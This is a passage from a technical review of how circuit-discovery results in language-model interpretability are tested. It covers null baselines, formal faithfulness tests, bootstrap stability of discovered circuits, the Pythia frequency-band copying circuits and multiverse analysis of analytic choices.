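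Seth and colleagues also compare circuits with equally large sets of model parts chosen by weight magnitude. This null rules out the possibility that a discovery method has simply picked the parts with large weights, which may strongly affect any task.

A researcher could also match the null by layer, drawing a random edge between the same two layers for each edge in the circuit. None of the works discussed here tries this. A circuit made up mainly of edges into the last few layers, which affect the logits most directly, might beat random edges from all over the model even if it contained the wrong heads. A layer-matched null would rule out an advantage that comes only from which layers the edges connect.

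### Five tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned these comparisons into formal tests. They applied the tests to the two Tracr programs, the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring circuits, and an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. Induction means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

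In the first three tests in the table, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so the circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis. In the last two, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is unremarkable, so the data must contradict this hypothesis for the circuit to pass.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit does better than the model on 40–60% of prompts | Full model |
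| Independence | The complement's score on a prompt is unrelated to the model's | The same scores, shuffled between prompts |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons | Edges from random paths added to the circuit |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | 100 random circuits |
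| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of cases | 100 random circuits, from the complement or from the whole model |

The Tracr circuits, whose mechanisms are known, passed all three of the strict tests. The circuits from trained models did much worse:

| Test | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
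| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Partial necessity, against the complement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the equivalence test, the IOI circuit did better than the full model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the Greater-Than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. The test measures only how often the circuit does better, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 5 above the model's on half of the prompts and 5 below it on the rest would pass, while one that was always 0.01 below would fail. The Tracr circuits tie with their models on every prompt, so the test does not apply, and Shi and colleagues count them as passing because they are correct by design.

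If a circuit performs the task alone, its complement's scores should be independent of the model's. Shi and colleagues tested this with HSIC, a statistic that can detect nonlinear relationships, and compared its value with those obtained after shuffling the scores. HSIC rounded to 0.001 for the induction, IOI and docstring circuits, but the p-value was 0.669 for induction and 0.01 for the other two. A circuit passes when the test detects no relationship, which is more likely with few data, so the induction circuit may have been helped by its dataset of only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

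To test whether circuits were minimal, Shi and colleagues estimated how much an irrelevant edge matters by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges. They drew 10,000 such edges for the IOI and Greater-Than circuits and 1,000 for each of the others. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits both contained edges that mattered no more than these random edges. About 20% of the IOI edges and 50% of the Greater-Than edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

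The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones. Shi and colleagues note that the random edges in this small model have almost no effect, so an edge can pass the test with only a tiny effect.

To pass the sufficiency test at the 5% significance level with 100 random circuits, the real circuit must beat at least 96 of them. If it beats all 100, the p-value is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. This is below the rank test's minimum of 0.0099 because the sufficiency test supports a weaker claim, that the circuit is better than over 90% of random circuits, whereas the rank test checks whether the circuit could itself be a random draw.

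Shi and colleagues made the test harder by using larger random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits still beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with 90%. This is the best evidence in the study that the published circuits contain something important. It also shows that random circuits are fragile, since even one that keeps 90% of the edges usually lacks something necessary for the task. If a published circuit were exactly right, a larger random circuit should match it only if it happened to contain the whole published circuit. The results roughly followed this pattern, more closely for induction than for docstring.

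In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from its complement. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing random edges.

Surprisingly, on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, replacing only the circuit's activations with ones from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing the whole model's. This did not happen with zero ablation. Corrupting only the circuit may do more damage because it mixes signals from two prompts, which can push the output further away, whereas a fully corrupted model responds normally to the corrupted prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

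### Why a random circuit can score above zero

Normalised faithfulness gives the empty circuit a score of 0, but a random circuit can score higher without containing anything useful. Wu and Barez found that random circuits and complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU and ARC Challenge, two collections of multiple-choice questions.

Their measure is called normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF). For a single question, it is

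NDF = 1 − min(|F(M) − F(C)| / |F(M) − F(∅)|, 1)

where F is the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the wrong ones. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model and 0 if it misses by at least the distance between the model and the floor. Wu and Barez introduced NDF because ordinary normalised faithfulness often fell outside the range from 0 to 1 on single questions, partly because of small denominators.

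Wu and Barez corrupt a prompt by replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeping the answer options. The model spreads its logits over the option letters on both the original and the corrupted prompt, and the score compares only the logits for those letters. A circuit that no longer carries information about the question can therefore produce logits fairly close to the model's on some prompts by chance.

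The formula then turns these accidents into a positive average. Suppose that on each of four questions the model scores 2 and the floor is 0, while a random circuit scores −1, 0.8, 5 and −2. The second score differs from the model's by 1.2, which gives an NDF of 0.4. The other three differ by more than 2, so each gets an NDF of 0, no matter how large the error. The average is 0.1, although the circuit has no information about the questions. The empty circuit's error always equals the distance to the floor, so its average is 0. A researcher who compared a circuit only with the empty one might interpret an average of 0.15 as partial success, even though random edges do just as well.

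The null also needs as many attempts as the real method. Wu and Barez's method makes up to nine paraphrases of a question, builds a circuit from each version, and keeps the circuit with the highest NDF. Choosing the best of ten would raise the score of random circuits too. But on MMLU astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Wu and Barez's method reached about 0.6 on MMLU with only 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges, so the extra attempts explain little of its success.

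Ordinary EAP-IG did much worse on single questions. It needed about 100,000 edges to beat one random circuit. Between roughly 50,000 and 200,000 edges, it also did worse than the best of ten random circuits, though this comparison favors the random circuits because EAP-IG had only one circuit to compare.

### The same search on a meaningless task

The random circuits above were not selected for high scores. A discovery method chooses from an enormous number of possible circuits, so it might find one that scores well by accident. Ruling this out requires running the same search where there is nothing to find.

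One way to get a null circuit is to use a task that the model does not perform. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* prunes a model to the few nodes it needs for a low loss on a task. In a later replication, the real task was to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". A nonsense version required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of around 95%. On the real task, about 10 nodes achieved a similar loss.

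The model had not learned to write "is" after male names, so the 30-node circuit cannot describe how it does so. The real task needed only a third as many nodes, which is some evidence that pruning found something real. But one nonsense task provides only one null circuit for comparison. A stronger test, which has only been proposed, would use many nonsense tasks and rank the size of the real circuit among the sizes of their circuits.

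Pruning may succeed on nonsense because ablations can cancel one another's effects. Each removal changes the output, and with enough nodes to choose from, the search can find a set of removals that together produce almost any answer. The remaining nodes then look like the mechanism, even though much of the result comes from the choice of what to remove. A possible remedy is to ablate random subsets of the excluded nodes instead of all of them, or to have an adversary choose the most damaging subset. A circuit that relies on a precise combination of removals would then fail. The adversary should have to choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break faithful circuits as well.

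This nonsense task could expose the problem because the score measured success at the task rather than similarity to the model. Measuring KL divergence from the full model would have ruled out the 30-node circuit. A comparable null for a search that uses KL divergence, also a proposal, would be to shuffle the model's outputs between prompts and search for a circuit that matches the shuffled outputs.

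A circuit can do better than a nonsense-task baseline and still leave out an important part of what the model does. In the full model, an attention head attends from the end of the phrase back to the person's name. The pruned circuit for the real task kept none of the query or key nodes that control where this head attends, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still produced the right pronouns because the value nodes it kept responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

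### The same search on an untrained network

Another option is to keep the task and replace the model with one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

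For circuits, it cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random. Its own experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, an older language model. These probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For a word's part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain that information, since much of it is already present in the token vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

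The choice of weights to randomise determines what the test rules out. In an experiment on the locations of places, the random copies of Pythia-160m kept the trained token vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did only slightly better than random ones, yet the z-score reached about 25 by the last layers, so the random copies must have varied very little.

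*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same test for circuits but does not run it on them. The test would need care, because an untrained language model typically gives every token nearly the same probability, whatever the prompt. The model and the empty circuit would then score almost the same, so normalised faithfulness would divide by a number close to zero. KL divergence would be close to zero for any circuit, so even a random one would look faithful.

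Scoring the circuits on the task itself would be more informative, because it would show whether the search can extract the behaviour from random weights. Similar searches have succeeded on image tasks, where removing the right parts of a random network left one that performed well. Good task performance therefore cannot distinguish a circuit learned in training from one that exists by accident, though this doesn't mean that circuits in trained models are accidents.

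### Which null suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable null |
|---|---|
| The circuit carries some information about the task | Empty circuit |
| These edges matter more than other edges | Random paths of equal size, ideally matched by layer |
| The circuit is specific to this task | Selection by weight size, or another task's circuit |
| The model depends on the circuit | Removal of random circuits, or of another task's circuit |
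| The discovery method finds mechanisms that are really there | The same search on a nonsense task or an untrained network |

Beating a random set of the same number of edges supports only a weak version of the second claim. Random sets break most of the model's routes and are not chosen by a search, so a circuit can beat them by a wide margin and still contain the wrong heads, include many unnecessary edges or be an artefact of the ablation. Losing to a random set, as EAP-IG's circuits did on single questions, is more informative, because there is little reason to think that such a circuit explains anything.

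Comparison with a null cannot show which of two circuits is better if both beat it, as can happen with two circuits that each keep one input of an OR gate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a small example to show how interventions can distinguish them. Suppose that both inputs, A and B, are 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. The model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0 because it leaves A out. If the researcher sets B to 1 instead, the circuit with only A makes the same error. Only the circuit with both inputs predicts the model's output every time.

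## Repeated discovery on new samples of data

A circuit can outperform every null circuit and still contain edges that the discovery method would not have selected using another hundred prompts from the same templates. Researchers usually run a discovery method once, on one set of prompts, and report the result. Running it again on different prompts shows how much of that result recurs.

### A circuit as an estimate

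Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimating averages from a sample, much like a survey. They begin with the effect of one edge on one prompt:

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x′*) = *L*(*x* with edge *e* corrupted) − *L*(*x*)

*x* is the clean prompt, *L* is a metric such as the logit difference, and the corrupted edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt *x′*. If corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.2, the edge's score is −0.3. The score might be −0.1 on another clean prompt, and using a different corrupted prompt could also change it.

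The researcher wants each edge's average score over all prompts of this kind, but can't run them all. The discovery method therefore averages each edge's score over a sample, ranks the edges by the size of their averages and keeps those above a cut-off.

A small error in an edge's average effect can change the circuit by moving the edge across the cut-off. Suppose the weakest edge included has a true average effect of 0.100 and the strongest edge excluded has 0.095. Each edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is about 0.005, as large as the gap between the two edges. If the errors are independent, the edges swap places in about 23% of samples, or about 36% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Reducing the 23% to 5% would take about 500 prompts. An edge with an effect of 0.5 would stay in the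 circuit, but a circuit with hundreds of edges is likely to have many with effects close to the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues measure this instability with a bootstrap. A researcher with a dataset of 100 prompts, for example, draws 100 from it with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and about 37 do not appear. The researcher runs the whole discovery procedure on the new sample, then repeats both steps many times. The spread of the resulting circuits approximates the spread that fresh datasets of the same size would produce.

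Méloux and colleagues compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 160, or 80% of each, have an index of 160/240, or 0.67. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which requires about 178 shared edges for circuits of this size. Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small would typically share one or two, for an index below 0.01, so even a low index can be far above chance.

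### How much the effects and the circuits vary

To separate the model's own variation from errors in the discovery method, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. EAP's fast gradient-based estimates were generally smaller and less spread out in absolute terms, but an edge's standard deviation often exceeded its mean. This larger relative spread makes the near ties at the cut-off harder to resolve.

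They conclude that an edge's signal is often weaker than the noise, which makes it risky to identify a stable circuit from a limited sample. But this comparison is for a single prompt. Averaging over 100 independent prompts divides the standard deviation by ten, so even if an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average would be accurate to about 10%. That is enough to identify the strong edges, but not to rank edges of similar strength.

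They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of model and task. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also repeated the discovery on newly generated datasets and, for two of the tasks, on paraphrased prompts. In the third task, subject-verb agreement, the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

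| Task and model | Error: bootstrap | Error: fresh data | Jaccard: bootstrap | Jaccard: fresh data | Jaccard: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
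| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

On average, the bootstrap gave a Jaccard index of 0.561 and a circuit error of 0.440. Fresh datasets gave 0.790 and 0.300, and paraphrases 0.799 and 0.150. The error for paraphrases is low partly because that test leaves out the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits did worst. On the five combinations that all three tests cover, the average index is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data and 0.80 for paraphrases.

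Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than individual edges survive sampling noise. But a bootstrap is supposed to imitate the differences between fresh datasets of the same size, so the two should give similar results. Redrawing the same prompts also should not raise the Llama IOI circuit's error from 0.15 to 0.66. The original datasets probably differed from the fresh ones in some other way, such as size or content, which may account for much of the gap.

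The table also shows that stability and quality are separate properties. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement disagree with the model on at least three quarters of prompts, yet they are more stable under the bootstrap than the Greater-Than circuits, which disagree on about a fifth. The perfect index for GPT-2 small on the agreement task comes from a circuit with a single edge.

### Changing the settings instead of the prompts

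Changing the settings can alter the circuit more than drawing a new sample does. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of estimator, averaging rule and ablation on the same data, and measured how much each circuit overlapped with a central one that they call the median circuit. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the Greater-Than task, the median circuit had 28 edges. Another setting gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the median circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits had nearly identical circuit errors, at 0.19 and 0.20.

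The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The size difference was more extreme for the base Llama model on the IOI task, where the median circuit had 7 edges and another setting produced one with 448. Their index was only 0.016, but this is 7/448, the highest value possible for circuits of these sizes, so the larger circuit must have contained every edge of the smaller one. When circuits differ greatly in size, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one is more informative than the Jaccard index.

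A more serious limitation is that very different circuits can have almost the same error, so the error may mainly reflect what the ablation left in place. On the IOI task, five settings produced circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama, and each disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 5 edges and one of 20 shared only one edge and had errors of 0.10 and 0.11. The empty circuit's error would show whether these edges contribute anything.

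(The KL divergences in the study are no help here, because they are implausibly small. The instruction-tuned Llama's IOI circuits have a divergence of about 0.000009 despite disagreeing with the model on most prompts. Dividing by the size of the vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens, would explain this, since undoing that division gives a more plausible 1.2.)

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and a handful in more than 80%. Changing the settings therefore changed which edges were in the circuit, but only within a small part of the model. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of around 0.2.

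The study gives good evidence that the selected edges depend on the sample and the settings. It gives weaker evidence about the circuits that researchers normally present as explanations, which often have hundreds of edges and reproduce the behaviour well. Unlike the exhaustive searches of toy networks, it does not prove that a model has several equally good circuits. Méloux and colleagues also make this distinction, because larger samples or better approximations might remove some of the instability.

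### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies larger circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. The task is the same in every band, so any difference between the circuits should come from the words.

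The researchers used four bands and a control condition that mixed words from all four in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three independent samples for each condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Most had between a few hundred and a few thousand edges. All 75 performed better than random edge sets. They were also all necessary for the task, since the rest of the model got at most one of the 225 test prompts right when a circuit's edges were ablated.

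The table shows the average Jaccard index for circuits from the same band and from different bands. The strict core is the set of edges found in all five conditions.

| Model | Jaccard: same band | Jaccard: different bands | Share of circuit accuracy from strict core | Benefit of added edges on other bands, relative to own band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
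| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable in every model, but it is tiny compared with the disagreement within a band. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges if they come from the same band (an index of 0.385) and about 54% if they come from different bands (0.366). A researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words would see a large difference, but almost all of it would also appear between two samples of rare words.

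The circuits' performance was much more consistent than their edges. On prompts from another sample in the same band, a circuit's accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on the original sample's test prompts, depending on the model. Accuracy also dropped only slightly, on average, between bands. Pythia-1.4b's circuits got 88% of answers right on their own band and 86% on others.

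That average hides an asymmetry between frequency bands. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on the higher ones, while circuits from the higher bands scored 71.7% on the lower ones. The paper's explanation is that the low-frequency circuits are larger and tend to contain the edges of the high-frequency ones. Results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, fit that explanation, since low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, a high-frequency circuit from the largest model only partly explains how that model copies rare words.

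### A shared core and the edges around it

The strict core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, is too small to explain the circuits' performance, especially in Pythia-1.4b, where it recovers only 14% of circuit accuracy. The majority core, which keeps every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. It seems that ACDC can select different routes for part of the computation, which would explain why few edges appear in every condition even though those found in most conditions are enough to do the task.

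To test whether the remaining edges specialise in a band, the researchers added edges from one band's circuit to the strict core and measured the gain on each band. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band that supplied the edges and by 73.3 points on the others, while random edges added only about one point. If the edges were specialised, the gain on the other bands should have been much smaller.

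According to the paper, these added edges were unique to the one band, but in all five models the gain matches the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, to the two decimals reported. Either the edges unique to a band can replace all the edges that several bands share, or the test added every edge of the circuit outside the core. The result shows that the gain transfers in either case, but it is evidence about the unique edges in particular only if the first explanation is correct.

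In another experiment, which did not use circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, to see whether the model would output the first prompt's target. Models with at least 160 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for two prompts in the same band. These models' internal states therefore seem to be interchangeable between bands, whichever edges ACDC keeps.

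The conclusion also held with a different discovery method, EAP-IG. Its edges differed substantially from ACDC's, with a Jaccard index between 0.28 and 0.60, but its circuits showed no consistent advantage on their own band either. At ACDC's circuit sizes, the EAP-IG circuits performed poorly, with an accuracy of 15% or less in the four larger models, so the researchers repeated the comparison with larger EAP-IG circuits that reached at least half of the model's accuracy. The largest advantage at any size was 4.6 points.

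### Would the tests notice a real difference?

Finding no difference means little unless the tests can detect one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore includes a positive control, in which small transformers learn two ways of answering and a cue at the start of the prompt determines which to use. With one cue, the model must find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. With the other, it must look up the token in a table it memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

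Seven of ten models learned both rules. The researchers then checked, without using circuit discovery, whether the rules used different components. Six models passed because ablating the attention heads in the last three of their four layers damaged copying and spared the memorised rule, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

In these six, the circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits from two samples of the same rule. Adding one rule's edges to the shared core did not help on the other rule. The same procedure showed broad transfer between frequency bands but none here, where the computations really differed.

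The control contains a very large difference that was built into the task and confirmed in advance. The test might fail to distinguish two mechanisms in a trained language model if they overlap more than those in the control. The researchers calculated that the frequency-band test has an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would appear to use the same circuit.

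The replication on subject-verb agreement supports the main result, with one small exception. Adding edges from one band's circuits to the shared core helped other bands 94–99% as much as it helped that band, and the majority core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The exception was Pythia-410m, whose circuits had a statistically significant own-band advantage of 1.9 points.

### Keeping a node's other edges

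Most circuit studies score a circuit by keeping whole components, and the Pythia study shows how misleading this can be. Under edge-level scoring, only the edges the discovery method selected carry clean activations. Under source-level scoring, if the method selected even one edge from a node, all of that node's outgoing edges stay clean. If a head in an early layer has 500 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them, edge-level scoring keeps only those three clean, while source-level scoring keeps all 500 clean.

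*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two scores on the strict core. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b, from about 12% to about 97%. In Pythia-1.4b, the core looks like a nearly complete explanation under source-level scoring, which restores the missing edges, but a failure under the other score.

The 85-point difference applies to this deliberately incomplete core. It must be much smaller for the complete circuits, because Pythia-1.4b's circuits already reached 88% with only their selected edges. Keeping the unselected edges doesn't always help, and in the IOI circuit it lowered the score. The effect depends on whether those edges support the right answer or oppose it.

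Measured stability also depends on the scoring rule. Two circuits that contain different edges from the same nodes count as different under edge-level scoring but identical under source-level scoring. A researcher who uses source-level scoring could therefore conclude that a circuit is stable when only its list of components is.

### Stability across parts of a task

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats variation between circuits as information about the model, whereas the studies discussed so far treat it mainly as a problem with the method. If a model has one procedure for addition, it should use the same circuit for two-digit and six-digit numbers. If the circuit changes with their length, the model may have learned several partial procedures, which may fail on longer inputs.

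Sun avoids the cut-off by keeping the scores of all edges, and calls this set of scores a soft circuit. He divides a task into subtasks, scores the edges on each with EAP-IG, and compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation of their scores. The correlation is 1 if the edges rank in the same order on both subtasks and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model's stability on a task is the average correlation between pairs of subtasks. If there are several sensible ways to divide the task, Sun uses the lowest average.

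He tested this on addition with Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, using 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't change the sum. The order did affect Gemma's accuracy, which was 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when it came after. Accuracy also dropped sharply between some neighbouring subtasks in different groups, such as from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% when the second had seven digits.

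The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold, much as a circuit depends on its cut-off. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one group, and most of the separate groups appear as the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.79. Sun also mapped the soft circuits in two dimensions without using a threshold and found similar clusters. But the link to accuracy is a correlation within one model. Harder problems may change both the edge scores and the error rate, without one causing the other.

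Sun's second case shows that more stability is not always better. The language model Phi-1.5 evaluated expressions made from "True", "False" and logical operators. When "not" was the only operator, adding parentheses could not change the answer, but the model used significantly different soft circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer. The soft circuits again differed, as they should, and accuracy held up much better. Whether a difference between circuits counts for or against the model therefore depends on whether the inputs call for the same computation, which researchers must know beforehand.

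In a third case, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking the models to reason step by step made their soft circuits significantly more stable. Sun divided the data at random here, so the subtasks differed only in their sample of questions, as in a bootstrap. He sees the result as preliminary evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more likely to reuse components. The length of the reasoning may also explain it. Written reasoning contains many more tokens than a short answer, and scoring edges over more tokens averages out more noise, which would raise the correlation even if the model reused nothing.

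Rank correlation and the Jaccard index can also lead to different conclusions about the same pair of circuits. Gemma-2-2b has more than 79,000 edges in Sun's graph. Two subtasks could share the same top 200 edges and still have a low rank correlation, because the order of the thousands of unimportant edges below them is mostly noise. So a correlation of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of a circuit is stable.

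### When the edges change and the behaviour does not

Sun and the Pythia study take different views of duplicate mechanisms. Sun argues that a model with several mechanisms for the same job has a longer description than a model with one, and that learning theory gives weaker guarantees of generalisation for longer descriptions. By this argument, structural differences matter even if the alternatives do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes structural differences mostly to the search, which has to choose between redundant edges and may choose differently after a small change in the data. The two claims are compatible if the first is about the model and the second is about the discovery method's output. But Sun uses that output to infer which mechanisms the model has. His comparisons would be more convincing with a baseline showing how much soft circuits differ between two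 samples of the same addition subtask, like the within-band index in the Pythia study.

The instability does not matter for some purposes. Any of the 75 circuits is enough to show that a small part of the model can do the copying task. Any of them could also be removed to disable copying, since removing any one left almost no correct answers. This also shows that the circuits are not independent alternatives like the two pairs of neurons in the XOR network.

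Instability due to redundancy is harmless only if the circuits preserve the function, and a test can show that only for the inputs it covers, as the XOR network illustrates. The Llama circuits that Méloux and colleagues found on the IOI bootstrap samples did not preserve the function even on the task itself, so redundancy does not make their instability harmless. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index weights every edge equally and could miss a stable "functional core" with a changing periphery. The Pythia circuits have roughly that structure, but nobody has yet shown that the Llama circuits do.

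Instability most undermines claims about particular edges. Across the five Pythia models, 57–82% of the edges in the universal core appeared in all three samples. Of the edges found in only one frequency band, about 1% appeared in all three samples and 87–93% appeared in just one. If a researcher explained how such an edge in a rare-word circuit helps the model handle rare words, the next run would most likely not find that edge.

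## Many defensible analyses of one behaviour compared

Most of the studies so far changed one setting at a time or drew new prompts. But two analysts studying the same behaviour independently would probably differ in several settings at once. To account for this, a multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports how often the conclusion changes.

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in psychology with *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, which reanalysed a study of 275 women. The original study had reported that single women were less religious during the fertile part of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). The researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. collected alternatives, mostly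 from the same research group's other papers, and ran all 120 consistent combinations, of which only seven gave a significant result.

A follow-up study of 502 women allowed 210 combinations, 88 of which gave a significant effect. The multiverse analysis showed that much of the disagreement came from how to classify women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner". Most combinations that counted them as being in a relationship gave no significant effect. A clearer question about relationships would have removed that choice.

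Méloux and colleagues had already varied several circuit-discovery settings at once. Mahale's much larger study, published in August 2026, examines changes in the conclusion drawn from a circuit as well as in its edges.

### From a circuit to a claim

Mahale was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Would two competent analysts using circuit discovery for this purpose submit the same explanation?

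The study uses GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It varies seven analytic choices, including the metric, the type of ablation, the way of corrupting prompts and the random seed. Every option comes from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the grid of options before running it. The grid contains 15,840 specifications, each with one option for every choice.

A fixed rule, written as ordinary code, turns each circuit into a short structured statement of the band of layers where the behaviour takes place and the circuit's size class. Two circuits count as the same claim if they match on both, even if they have no edges in common. Circuits in the same layers count as different claims if one is much larger.

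Of the specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The other 52.3% did not, mostly because of a threshold rule that Mahale had set in advance, and in some cases because one of the seven discovery objectives in the software library does not run on the library's standard task.

### Flip rate and modal share

The flip rate is the share of all pairs of specifications that lead to different claims. The modal share is the share of specifications that lead to the most common claim.

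Suppose ten analysts study the same behaviour. Six place it in the early layers, three in the late layers and one in the middle. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 18 agree (15 on the early layers and three on the late layers) and 27 disagree, so the flip rate is 27/45, or 0.60. The modal share is also 0.60, since six of the ten chose the early layers, but the two measures can differ. If the other four analysts had each made a different claim, the modal share would still be 0.60, but the flip rate would be 30/45, or 0.67.

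In Mahale's study, two specifications drawn at random would lead to different claims 73.2% of the time (the flip rate), and the most common claim came from 41.1% of specifications (the modal share).

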